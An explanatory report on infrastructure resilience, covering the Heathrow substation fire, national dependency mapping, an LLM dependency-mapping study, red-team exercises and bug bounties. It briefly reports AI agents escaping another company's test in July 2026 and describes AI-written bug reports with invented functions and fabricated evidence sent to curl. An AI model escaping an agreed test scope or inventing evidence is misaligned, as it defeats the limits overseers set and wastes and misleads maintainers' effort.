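The most likely cause was moisture in a bushing, one of the insulated connectors that carry high-voltage current into a transformer. National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the transformers, had found high moisture in oil samples taken from the bushing in July 2018. Under its own guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". Staff recorded the reading but did not act on it, and no later check caught the omission. The company also scored each transformer's wear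 on a scale where 100 meant the end of its working life. Transformer 3 scored 12.7, but the score left out bushings because engineers can replace them separately.

National Grid postponed basic maintenance on Transformer 3 several times. In 2021 it gave priority to riskier work elsewhere, and in 2022 a problem with Transformer 1 prevented the maintenance. In September 2024 the grid needed North Hyde in service because of a defect at a neighboring substation. Only a scheduling decision connected that defect to the damp bushing, which makes it a logical link of the sort Petit and Lewis describe. NESO says engineers could have used the maintenance shutdown to take new oil samples, but it does not claim that the maintenance itself would have prevented the fire, since oil sampling is a separate job.

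The fire suppression system was not working in 2022 and was still out of service when an assessor checked it in July 2024. NESO could not establish whether a working system would have made a difference. National Grid handled the overdue maintenance and the broken suppression system through separate processes and had no procedure for assessing their combined effect on the site.

### Three supplies that could not replace one another

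Heathrow gets its electricity through three supply points, and North Hyde fed only one of them. The airport nevertheless decided to close at 1:11 a.m. on March 21. Its chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, told the House of Commons Transport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025) that a limited number of flights began that afternoon and that the airport opened fully at 4 a.m. the next day. Heathrow therefore had no flights for about 15 hours and did not reopen fully for nearly 27. Nigel Wicking, who heads the committee representing its airlines, said that 1,300 flights were cancelled and nearly 300,000 passengers were disrupted. Another 120 aircraft had to divert or turn back, and by 5:30 a.m. Britain had no space left for diverted planes.

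Each of Heathrow's three supply points powers a different part of the airport. The one that failed served several terminals and some systems shared across the airport, so Heathrow needed all three to operate normally. Generators kept the runways and essential safety systems working, and the other two supply points still had power, but neither the generators nor those supply points could immediately take over the lost load.

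The airport kept the three supplies apart because, if they were permanently connected, a fault on the outside network could send damaging currents through the airport's own cables. To move a terminal from one supply to another, engineers have to switch equipment by hand in a set order, and Heathrow's plan allowed 10 to 12 hours for this. They began at about 2 a.m., had power back in every terminal by 10:56 a.m. and finished work on the wider network at 2:23 p.m. Staff then had to check the safety systems before letting passengers in.

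Three large data centers also lost their supply from North Hyde but kept running on their own generators. On a map of the outside network, the data centers and the affected part of the airport would look alike, each with an arrow from the same substation. They differed in the equipment on the customers' side of the meter, which such a map leaves out.

The outage also had effects that few people would think to include in a dependency map. Two ambulance stations could not use their secure drug rooms, about 15 sets of traffic signals stopped working, and several train stations closed although the trains could still run. NESO notes that the effects on roads and railways might have been worse if the fire had started during the day.

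People still disagree about whether Heathrow could have reopened sooner. Wicking told the MPs that Terminal 5 could have been ready for returning flights by late morning. Heathrow's board commissioned a review led by the former transport secretary Ruth Kelly. Travel Weekly's *Heathrow vindicated over shutdown for now* quotes the review's finding that parts of the airport might have opened a couple of hours earlier at most, for limited flights, and that most cancellations would still have happened. In Heathrow's *Kelly Review published* (2025), Kelly said that other choices on the day "would not have materially changed the outcome". If she is right, only action taken before the fire could have prevented the closure.

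### Who knew what before the fire

Heathrow's engineers knew that losing one supply point would stop operations for many hours, and they had a written plan for it. Kelly's review found that people outside the technical team knew less about how long such an outage could last and which systems it would affect. The airport's risk register rated the loss as high-impact and unlikely. It also listed two ideas for reducing the risk, including a ring of cable to make switching more flexible, but Heathrow had not fully explored either. NESO found no evidence that the airport had rehearsed the unplanned loss of a supply point.

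Heathrow considered the event unlikely because it expected an "uninterruptable" supply from the outside network except in limited circumstances. Britain's transmission network delivered 99.99993 percent of supply in 2023–24, equivalent to about 22 seconds without power for everyone if the interruptions were spread evenly. But interruptions affect particular places, and the engineering standards do not guarantee supply at any single point. They require the network to cope with the loss of some equipment, and NESO found that the network serving North Hyde had met them.

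National Grid had records of the damp bushing and the broken suppression system. National Grid, NESO and SSEN Distribution (which runs the local network) all knew that North Hyde supplied Heathrow. But they told the review that they had not known how the airport had arranged its internal network or how losing a supply point would affect it. NESO found no regulation that required them to ask.

Heathrow therefore knew how much damage an outage would do, and National Grid had evidence that the supply was less reliable than Heathrow believed, but neither had both pieces of information, which together would have made the risk look urgent. Mapping alone might not have prevented the bushing's failure, because National Grid's guidance already called for replacing it, whoever the customer was. But a shared map would have given National Grid a stronger reason to check its backlog at this site and Heathrow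 a stronger reason to pay for faster switching.

Wicking had raised a related worry with Heathrow managers in the days before the fire. Thieves had stolen cable from around some of the airport's power supply, and one theft had put out the runway lights for a time, so he wanted to understand the airport's overall resilience better. He did not predict a transformer fire, but an honest answer would have included the 10 to 12 hours.

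### Critical customers that the network companies cannot identify

Britain designates some sites and systems as critical national infrastructure, across 13 sectors including energy, transport, health and water. NESO reports that companies running energy networks do not know which of their customers have this status. The government keeps the designations secret for security reasons. It tells most operators about their own designation, but they are unlikely to know about anyone else's.

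SSEN has a register of people who may be particularly vulnerable in a power cut, and it had texted them all an update by 3:37 a.m., but it has no equivalent list of critical sites. A list alone would not give those sites priority when engineers restore power, because network companies' licenses generally forbid them to discriminate between customers. No rule covering all 13 sectors requires critical operators to keep working through a power cut, although some sectors, such as water, have their own continuity rules.

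Telling the network companies which sites are critical would help most with sites whose importance is not obvious. Heathrow's importance was obvious, since every engineer involved knew it was Europe's largest airport. They lacked a description of what would happen if one supply failed, which a designation as critical does not include.

### The British and American national maps

Britain has been building a national dependency map. In 2020 the government began gathering data on links between sectors, and the Cabinet Office and two security agencies have since developed a tool called the CNI Knowledge Base. Each of the 13 sectors has a lead government department, which identifies the sector's essential functions, the assets behind each function and the effect of losing them. Analysts are then meant to map the links between sectors and look for single points of failure. When NESO reported in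 June 2025, this last step was unfinished and nobody could say how long it would take. Finishing it depends on every department contributing and on infrastructure operators volunteering a good deal of information.

The United States tried something similar in 2019, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as generating electricity and supplying water. CISA wanted to trace how a failure could spread from one industry to another, which is difficult with a list of important buildings. In March 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that most of the infrastructure officials and operators it interviewed had little involvement in the new framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. Some could not tell where their own organizations fit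 in. GAO also found that no more than 14 of 56 states and territories had sent updates to CISA's older program for listing the most important assets in any year since 2017.

Both governments need information that belongs mostly to private companies, which see little immediate benefit in providing it. Maps also go out of date. If a hospital changes its software supplier or an airport rewires a terminal and no one reports the change, the map becomes wrong without anyone noticing.

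The fire has led to some corrective measures. *NESO's North Hyde report* (2025), the UK government's formal response that November, included an action plan and a commitment to an Energy Resilience Strategy. The government says it is working with NESO and industry to carry out all 12 of the review's recommendations. National Grid has reviewed its oil sampling and is re-testing the substations that serve strategic infrastructure. It also planned to install North Hyde's replacement transformer farther from the others. These are mostly promises and reviews, and none shows how many critical sites can now lose a supply and keep operating.

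Even with a finished map, planners would still have to decide what to strengthen first. The obvious method is to protect the nodes with the most connections. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, compared it with a method that also considers past failures. They used nine years of US records to find counties where severe power cuts keep recurring, then simulated how failures there would spread through linked power and communications networks. The two methods gave different priorities for protection. The simulation does not prove that the second method's priorities are better, but it suggests that planners should not rely only on how the network is connected.

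### A dependency that belonged to no sector

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. The computers crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters were among those affected, and flights and medical appointments were cancelled in many countries. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one by one.

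This was a common-cause failure. Airlines and banks stopped because they had bought the same product, which failed everywhere at once, not because one sector's failure had spread to the other. An official mapping air travel would have recorded airports, fuel, air traffic control and electricity, and one mapping health care would have recorded hospitals, drugs and water. Neither had an obvious reason to list a background security program that customers had bought to make themselves safer. Software suppliers are not one of Britain's 13 sectors, although a map that goes down to individual suppliers could include them.

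Backups that ran the same software did not help, which left their owners in the same position as the dispatch center with its two phone companies. An organization can check for this by comparing lists of the software on its main and backup systems. A national mapper would need such lists from thousands of organizations, in a form that made the same product recognizable in each.

### Can language models draw the map?

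Much of the information for a dependency map already exists in manuals, engineering plans and inspection reports, but reading them takes skilled people a long time. Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues at Louisiana State University tested whether language models could draft such a map (*An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling*, 2026). They took one document from each of nine gas, water and electricity projects, some real and some invented. They first read the documents themselves and compiled a reference list of 284 entities, such as pumps and controllers, and 102 dependencies between them.

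Three models then read the same documents separately. Each listed the entities it found and proposed dependencies between them, citing a supporting passage for each one. Later steps checked whether each passage supported the claim, matched names that referred to the same thing, and discarded links that did not fit a fixed vocabulary. The models did not have to agree on a dependency for it to be kept. Requiring agreement would have removed nearly all of them, since only 6 of the 221 dependencies left at the end came from more than one model.

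| What the system had to find | In the reference list | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 284 | 197 | 69.4% |
| Dependencies: both ends and the direction | 102 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Dependencies: both ends, direction and type of relationship | 102 | 1 | 1.0% |

The system was fairly good at finding entities but very poor at finding the dependencies between them. It also produced many extra entities, and only 7.3 percent of the 2,692 different entities it proposed matched the reference list. Many of the others were probably real but too detailed for the list, such as individual parts of control equipment.

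The system missed most of the dependencies because the entities it named did not match those on the reference list. Of the 215 pairs it proposed, only 20 connected two entities that were both on the list. Four of those 20 were correct, two pointed the wrong way, and the other 14 did not match any reference dependency. More consistent naming would probably have recovered more dependencies, but 4 correct out of 20 suggests that naming was not the only problem.

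These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in general. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the best models of 2026 are far more capable. The matching was strict, so the system got no credit for "waste water treatment plant" when the list had "wastewater treatment plant". The output had not been through the human review that the design calls for, and the trial did not measure how much that review would improve it or how long it would take. The trial also did not check how closely independent annotators would agree on the reference list, or try asking one model to draw the whole graph. It does show that a system can identify most of the equipment in a document and still miss nearly all the connections, so tests of stronger models should score the two separately.

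Heathrow's switching plan was in the airport's files and the moisture reading was in National Grid's, so even a model that read perfectly could not have connected them without access to both. Nurjahan and colleagues ran their models on local computers partly so that operators would not have to send sensitive plans elsewhere. That removes one objection to using such a tool, but companies would still have to agree to pool their files.

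Companies have good reason to be cautious, because a map of single points of failure would also help an attacker. This danger became public in 2014, when findings from a confidential study of the US power grid leaked. NESO withheld the appendix that describes Heathrow's current electrical layout. NESO recommends that operators of critical sites talk openly with the energy companies that supply them, which would spread the information much less widely than a national database would. At Heathrow, one such conversation could have been enough if someone at SSEN or National Grid had asked the airport's engineers how long they would need to recover from losing a supply point.

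## Red-team exercises: Eligible Receiver 97 and the tests that followed

Heathrow had a written plan for losing one of its electricity supplies but had apparently never rehearsed an unplanned loss. A rehearsal shows whether people can carry out a plan, and a red-team exercise adds an opponent.

### Authority, rules and referees

Breaking into someone else's computers is usually a crime, so the organizers first need written permission from a person with authority over the target. They then agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the attackers may touch, which tools they may use, how much damage they may do and who can stop the test. A few people inside the target organization know about the exercise and can step in if something goes wrong. In a "no-notice" exercise nobody else knows, so the defenders have to treat whatever they see as real.

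A red team attacks, a blue team defends, and referees supervise both. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes an exercise in which controllers kept events on schedule while evaluators at every site compared the defenders' actions with the expected ones. The evaluators' observations filled more than 1,000 pages. The organizers use notes like these to write a report on how far the attackers got, who noticed and what needs fixing.

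The Pentagon later ran its exercises in a cycle designed to make repairs more likely. Its operational testing office, DOT&E, had specialists examine the systems openly about six months before an exercise, so that the owners could fix problems before the red team arrived. Others helped with repairs after both the examination and the exercise. According to DOT&E's *Information Assurance*, the evaluators also compared results over time and could recommend a harder attack for the next cycle.

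In a live test, the attackers try to enter systems in everyday use. In a tabletop exercise, participants hear about an imaginary attack and explain what they would do. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can cover disasters that nobody could safely stage, but the answers depend on what the participants believe about their own systems. If they wrongly think that a backup works, the discussion will proceed as if it does. A live test can expose the mistake, but it may also disrupt a real service.

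Electricity companies are especially reluctant to take that risk. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that few grid operators would allow simulated attacks on their live systems. The US Department of Energy therefore funds an exercise called Liberty Eclipse, in which a red team attacks an isolated power system on an island in New York. Utility staff can practice defending that system, but their own networks remain untested.

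### Real intrusions and an imaginary blackout

Eligible Receiver was a series of exercises that tested how the US military handled a crisis. The 1997 exercise was the first large one to focus on attacks on computer networks. According to *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016), Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), proposed it. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and also protects government systems.

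Minihan needed a year to get permission. The agency's lawyers relied on a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests if the secretary of defense consented in writing. They restricted the attackers, a team of 25 NSA staff, to equipment and software that anyone could buy. The NSA's counsel had to approve every step the team took. Hardly anyone knew about the exercise, and security staff who noticed the counsel's odd working hours began investigating him for espionage. The one security officer who learned the truth had to pretend to keep investigating until the exercise ended.

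The Joint Chiefs of Staff's declassified slides, *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, list five of the military's major commands, the CIA, the FBI and the departments of State, Justice and Transportation among the participants. The slides describe two parts of the exercise, a simulated attack on national infrastructure and an actual attack on defense networks. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018) uses other declassified papers to describe a third part, which involved physical attacks.

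| Part of the exercise | What took place | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on power and emergency phone lines in eight cities and on the island of Oahu | A tabletop exercise, based on assessments of real weaknesses | How officials would respond to such an attack |
| Attacks on military computers and communications | Real intrusions and disruption | Whether attackers could get in and whether staff would notice |
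| A ship hijacking and hostage-taking | Role-play and fictional reports | How officials would handle physical attacks at the same time |

After more than three months of preparation, the red team began its attack on June 9, 1997. The organizers had set aside two weeks, but the team penetrated the defense networks so thoroughly that the exercise ended in four days. On the first day the attackers entered the command center that would transmit the president's orders in a war. In most systems they left only a marker to prove they had been there. In some they altered messages, deleted files or shut down services. One officer wrote to his commander, "I don't trust my command-control," in a message that the red team intercepted.

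The weaknesses were ordinary. Some computers had no passwords, others had obvious ones, and staff gave confidential details to strangers. John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense from 1997 to 1999, told Frontline that the red team's success rate was only a tenth of 1 percent (*John Hamre*, 2003). He said this was enough because full control of one machine can give an intruder access to a whole network. An inspector who checked each machine separately might have reported the same result as a 99.9 percent pass rate.

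### What the defenders noticed

Hamre recalled that for the first three days nobody believed they were under a cyberattack. According to Kaplan, a briefing after the exercise concluded that only a few officers had realized what was happening, and that they had no guidelines or chain of command to follow. It credited only one person in the department with responding effectively, a Marine technical officer in the Pacific who saw a server behaving strangely and disconnected it on his own initiative.

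Officials who assessed the whole crisis recognized more of it. An exercise briefing held by the National Security Archive, a research organization at George Washington University, describes attacks that had moved from civil to military targets and spread from the mainland to the Pacific. These officials also had fictional reports of more than a dozen attacks on power systems, so they could recognize a campaign more easily than a technician with one faulty server could.

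Even after an attack was recognized, it could be unclear who should deal with it. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) quotes a Marine general's observation that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country. That distinction would decide whether the police or the military took charge.

The red team also came across real intruders, and Kaplan says their connections could be traced to French internet addresses. So outsiders were already using weaknesses that the Pentagon's leaders did not yet take seriously.

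Some Pentagon specialists had known about the problem for years. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998) records CIA director George Tenet's testimony about 38,000 test attacks that a defense agency made on Defense Department systems in 1995. The testers succeeded 65 percent of the time, and 63 percent of the attacks went undetected. Hamre, then the Pentagon's budget chief, replied, "Ken, you're giving me a headache," when Minihan briefed him on the danger a few weeks before Eligible Receiver.

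After the exercise, Hamre attended a presentation that included recordings of officers giving their passwords to strangers. He asked the generals and colonels in the room who was responsible for fixing the problem, and nobody was. The 1995 tests had already shown that the computers were easy to break into. The exercise made senior people care about the problem and exposed a gap in command that no test of individual machines would have found.

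### How far the conclusions can be trusted

The argument about Eligible Receiver has mostly concerned electricity. Prospect's *Electro paranoia* describes one school of thought that saw proof that a few specialists could wage war on the United States and another that saw mostly hype. Some newspapers reported that the red team had broken into the electricity networks serving Los Angeles, New York and Washington. But the Joint Chiefs' slides label the attack on power systems as simulated, and Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* (2017) also describes it as a tabletop game.

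Later accounts still blur the difference. Sobczak's article begins by listing infrastructure among the systems the hackers broke into, and Martelle writes that they showed they could compromise civilian networks. In a 1998 speech, Hamre said the Pentagon had not let the team take down the power system, "but we made them prove that they knew how to do it." By 2003 he guessed that they had "laid out a theoretical argument", which fits the slides better. The utilities did not take part, so nobody who ran a grid could point out where the plan might fail. Hamre thought that almost every large utility had someone who knew how to switch off the computer and restore power by hand.

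George Smith made the skeptical case in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argued that the attack on emergency phone lines depended on a false internet message causing mass panic, although many households were not online and many internet users had learned to recognize hoaxes. He also objected that the Pentagon would not release its evidence, and that those who raised the alarm often stood to gain from spending on security. The NSA did have an interest in the result, since Minihan had been seeking more money for information warfare and his agency supplied the idea for the exercise and the attackers.

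These objections are strong against the claims about the grid but much weaker against the findings on military networks, where the intrusions were real and the owners had to repair their systems. Minihan told the Senate that the exercise understated the danger, because a sophisticated enemy would have better tools and more time. The red team's chief targeting officer said the team had done only about 30 percent of what it could have. But the team had advantages a foreign enemy would lack, including helpers inside military buildings and no fear of arrest.

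Organizers' choices can make an exercise overstate or understate the danger. A columnist for The Register (2006) complained that cyberattack simulations are designed to overwhelm the players whatever they do, and ignore the resilience and expertise of ordinary citizens. Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, described the opposite problem to Sobczak. When a red team wins too quickly, military organizers often restart the exercise with tighter limits on the attackers so that everyone else can continue training. This is reasonable when thousands of people are taking part, but Lin warned that readers of the final report may not realize how much damage the attackers could have done.

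A real incident soon provided independent evidence of the failures seen in the exercise. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in the Gulf, intruders entered Defense Department systems through a well-known software flaw. Officials feared the start of a coordinated attack. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California, and Israeli police arrested a suspected accomplice. The break-ins did little damage, and Smith considered them a nuisance. But the Joint Chiefs' slides list the same failures, including poor detection, unresolved legal questions and difficulty responding quickly.

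### What the Pentagon repaired

Repairs to individual systems began soon after the exercise. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily censored set of Department of Defense after-action slides, records that the NSA had given the agency that ran the networks 80 percent of its list of vulnerabilities and expected to finish by August 1. Specialists visited the affected commands, and the plan was to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. The agency was still restoring its systems.

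The Pentagon took longer to close the gap in command. In December 1998, a year and a half after the exercise, it created a joint task force to defend its networks, and the task force reported directly to Hamre. After several reorganizations, the task force became part of US Cyber Command, whose origins Martelle traces directly to Eligible Receiver. But the February break-ins also pushed the Pentagon to act.

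Lin questioned how long the effect lasted. He told Sobczak that a flurry of activity gave way to other priorities, including two wars, and that the military's attention to the subject rose and fell with the news. Hamre was more positive. He said in 2003 that security awareness had improved enormously, although he thought most of American society was still several years behind the Pentagon.

Secrecy has limited what outsiders could learn from the exercise. Censors withheld all four pages between the heading "What happened?" and the observations in the after-action slides. Michael Sare, who led the red team, used freedom of information requests to get papers about his own exercise released, and more than 20 years later he was still surprised that so much remained classified. Some secrecy made sense while the flaws were unfixed, but hospitals and power companies with the same kinds of organizational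 weakness could not study the evidence.

### Britain tests its banks every year

A single exercise cannot show whether an industry is improving. British financial regulators have run a program of live tests called CBEST since 2014. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* explains that the regulators require the tests for firms important to the whole financial sector. Threat intelligence specialists first work out who might plausibly attack a firm and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the systems the firm uses to serve customers.

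Until 2023, only the participating firms saw the results, according to *Cyber focus* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Linklaters. The regulators now publish an anonymized yearly summary of common weaknesses, which lets other firms learn from them without giving attackers a guide to any particular bank.

The 2024 and 2025 summaries are very similar. In both years, testers found weak or badly stored passwords, staff accounts with more access than they needed, and systems with missing updates or inconsistent settings. Firms had not divided their networks well enough to contain an intruder, their monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and outsiders could deceive their staff. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* adds that some firms detected the testers but could not contain them, and its *2025 CBEST thematic* adds that some help desks did not properly check callers' identities.

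These are much the same weaknesses as the Pentagon's in 1997. Each summary covers only the firms tested in the latest cycle, so the same weaknesses could reappear even if every firm tested earlier had fixed the problems in its report. Regulators could show whether firms fix their weaknesses by publishing how many remained when testers returned to the same firm.

The Bank of England offers a partial explanation, warning that quick fixes often correct one flaw without addressing its cause, such as an incomplete inventory of equipment or poor oversight of suppliers. If a bank changes one exposed password but its staff keep saving passwords in spreadsheets, the next tester will find another. The Bank therefore advises firms to check that a fix works and has reduced their exposure, not just that a list of tasks is complete.

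The 2025 summary covers 13 assessments, in which the testers recorded 469 successful steps, or about 36 per assessment. Nobody can calculate a success rate without the number of attempts. The 13 assessments also cover only a small part of the financial sector. The regulators introduced a similar scheme for a wider range of firms in 2024.

The European Central Bank published a framework for similar tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required financial firms selected by the authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, so testers have time to move slowly and avoid attention, as a patient intruder would. Afterwards the attackers and defenders must review the attack together so the defenders can see which signs they missed. The detailed results remain confidential, so outsiders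 have little basis for judging which weaknesses recur across Europe.

### What CISA's red team found

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published more detailed accounts of individual tests, without naming the organizations. In 2023 it described a test of a large infrastructure organization with mature security. The organization failed to notice the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. An extra login check did keep the team out of one sensitive business system.

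In July 2024 CISA reported on a no-notice test of a federal agency. Soon after the red team got in, it told its contacts at the agency about an unpatched system, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. Defenders worked in separate teams, and bureaucratic procedures slowed them down. The red team also found that it could reach outside organizations through their connections to the agency, a dependency that an inspection of the agency alone could have missed.

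A third report, from November 2024, covered another infrastructure organization. Its security staff already knew about one of the weaknesses the red team used, but its leaders had made fixing it a low priority because they misjudged the likelihood and impact of an attack. The red team first got in through software that a previous security tester had left behind.

All three reports describe poor monitoring, and two describe a known weakness that had not been fixed. CISA chose which tests to publish, so the reports cannot show how common each failure is.

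A red team's report is also a poor guide to how many weaknesses remain. A team that finds one way in has little reason to look for all the others, and the agreed scope may exclude the supplier or partner that a real attacker would use. An organization that fixes every item in the report may therefore still be open to attack by routes the team didn't take.

### Attackers that nobody imagined

CBEST's tests are realistic because they are based on attackers that specialists consider plausible. In 2025 the most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deception of staff or a malicious insider. But testers and defenders draw on much the same knowledge of past attacks, so they may overlook the same possibilities. A scenario in which AI agents escape from another company's test, as they did in July 2026, would have seemed far-fetched a year earlier.

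Public results from exercises with AI attackers are scarce. The Bank of England lists automation with AI among the methods of highly capable attackers, but it groups its findings by the defenders' weaknesses, so they do not show whether AI made the attacks more successful. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), one of the regulators behind CBEST, said that recent AI developments had contributed to a greater focus on resilience and recovery. In the United States, CISA and its industry partners held two tabletop exercises about AI security incidents in 2024 and published a guide to sharing information during such incidents in January 2025. The guide records what participants thought they would need, which is weaker evidence than a live test.

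AI could make live tests cheap enough for organizations that have never had one, but it would also make the rules of engagement harder to enforce. One lawyer could approve every step taken by 25 people in 1997, but could not have done so for the more than a thousand agents in OpenAI's July test. An AI red team therefore needs technical barriers that keep it within the agreed scope, and someone has to test those barriers before the exercise begins.

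## Bug bounties: from the Pentagon's first program to curl

A bug bounty pays for each separate flaw, so the people searching have a reason to continue after the first one, whereas a red team can stop once it has found a way in.

### How a bounty works

An organization that offers a bounty first publishes the bounty's scope, meaning the systems that outsiders may test. Google's bounty for its open-source software, for example, covers the latest versions of programs in the company's public repositories. The organization also promises not to take legal action against people who stay within scope and follow its rules. Without that promise, a well-meaning tester could be prosecuted for breaking into a computer. But an organization can give permission only for its own systems, so the promise does not cover its suppliers' computers.

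Rewards usually rise with the severity of the flaw. Google's range from $100 to $31,337 and also depend on the project's importance, as Poireault reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). When several people report the same flaw, usually only the first receives a reward.

Triage takes most of the organization's effort. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes how seven experienced maintainers shared this work at curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Someone usually replied to a new report within an hour, and the team then spent anywhere from hours to several days assessing it. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. For the small fraction that described real vulnerabilities, they worked with the reporter to agree on a severity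 and write a first patch.

Most programs also ask finders to keep a flaw secret until the owner has fixed it. The curl team publishes every report after handling it, including those it rejects, so outsiders can check its decisions.

### What the money buys and what it attracts

A company that hires testers pays a few people a fixed fee whether or not they find anything. A bounty can draw hundreds of people with different skills and habits, and the company pays only those who succeed. In *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for others, attributes the method's power to the large number of skilled people looking.

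Paying only for results also shifts the financial risk to the searchers. Many therefore start with flaws that are quick to find, so they often find the same ones. Few can afford to spend a month on a difficult part of the system for a reward they may never get. A searcher whose report is rejected loses only the time spent on it, so searchers have little reason to hold back weak reports.

A reward that discourages guessing when a report takes a day to write can encourage it when reports cost almost nothing to produce. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and a searcher values a day's work at $200. A report that takes a day is worth writing only if it has at least a 40 percent chance of success. If an AI tool can produce a report for $1, it is worth sending even at a chance of 1 in 500. The organization may then spend an hour or more checking each of about 500 reports to find a valid one.

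### Hack the Pentagon

In April 2016, the US Defense Department opened five of its websites to outside testers for 24 days. It was the federal government's first bug bounty, according to *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016). Participants had to pass background checks (Lemos, 2016). HackerOne recruited them and helped sort their reports, the first of which arrived 13 minutes after the program began.

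| Hack the Pentagon, April 18 to May 12, 2016 | |
|---|---|
| People who registered | 1,410 |
| People who sent at least one report | more than 250 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid and unique flaws | 138 |
| Rewards | about $71,200 |
| Cost of the whole contract | $150,000 |

About one report in nine described a real flaw that was new to the program. The true-positive rate is higher because it also counts duplicate reports of real flaws. Individual participants earned between $100 and about $15,000, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Hacked The Pentagon And Found Quite A Few Bugs*.

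In remarks published by Harvard's Belfer Center, then Defense Secretary Ash Carter said the department had fixed all 138 flaws a little more than a month after the pilot ended.

The department also presented the program as a bargain. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* puts the cost at less than $1,100 per flaw and cites the department's estimate that an outside firm would have charged $1 million for a similar audit. The firm would have needed to find 920 flaws at that price to match the bounty's cost per flaw.

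The bounty probably did save money, but the comparison makes it look better than it was. The contract price excludes the time the department's own staff spent on repairs. A hired auditor can also report which parts of a system they examined and found sound, whereas a bounty gives no assurance that anyone looked at them. And cost per flaw counts trivial and serious flaws equally. One participant said he had easily found low-impact flaws of a kind common to almost all websites, but nothing he considered high-risk. The five websites were also much safer to open to strangers than the military networks that the NSA's team had entered in 1997.

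Hack the Army, a later program that ran for three weeks at the end of 2016, covered recruiting websites. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017), 371 registered researchers reported 118 flaws that the department had not known about, some of which an attacker could have combined to cause a serious breach. A bounty program that prices each flaw separately can miss this danger unless it also rewards people who show how flaws can be combined.

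By 2018 the department was on its sixth public program. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released* (2018) reports more than 150 valid flaws in 20 days and more than $150,000 in rewards. That is about $1,000 per flaw, roughly twice the average reward in 2016, although the systems and the severity of the flaws differed.

### Why curl stopped paying

The curl project opened its bug bounty in 2019 and had received almost 600 reports by September 2025. When the program closed, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. That is about $1,150 per flaw, close to the Pentagon's figure. But curl's figure doesn't include the maintainers' time, which was the larger problem.

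People had begun to send AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg analyzed one in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function named in the report was not in the program, the crash it described did not happen, and the technical evidence was invented. Such a report can look professional, so a maintainer has to investigate before rejecting it. Stenberg described the burnout of having to say "This isn't real" many times a day.

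The curl project ended bounty payments on January 31, 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. Stenberg did not object to AI as such. A Swedish news site, quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, reported that he already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

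### Better reports, and many more of them

Ending the rewards seemed to work at first. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of reports had dropped substantially. But the project had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so he could not tell which change was responsible. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

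The reports came back, and in his weekly email of April 11, 2026, Stenberg estimated that they were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. In his email of May 18, he compared the 18 reports the project had received on one day that month with two months' worth two years earlier. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Stenberg described an average of more than one report a day and a workload heavy enough to worry his wife. The project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July.

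These reports were much better than the earlier ones. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all produced with some help from AI, and they were typically accurate. They were also far too long, and curl's disclosure policy now asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words. The main weakness was that the AI tools often could not tell whether a mistake they found in the code put anyone at risk.

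In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had chosen to join, sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. So 91 percent of the findings pointed to a real problem, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, which probably reduced the number it counted.

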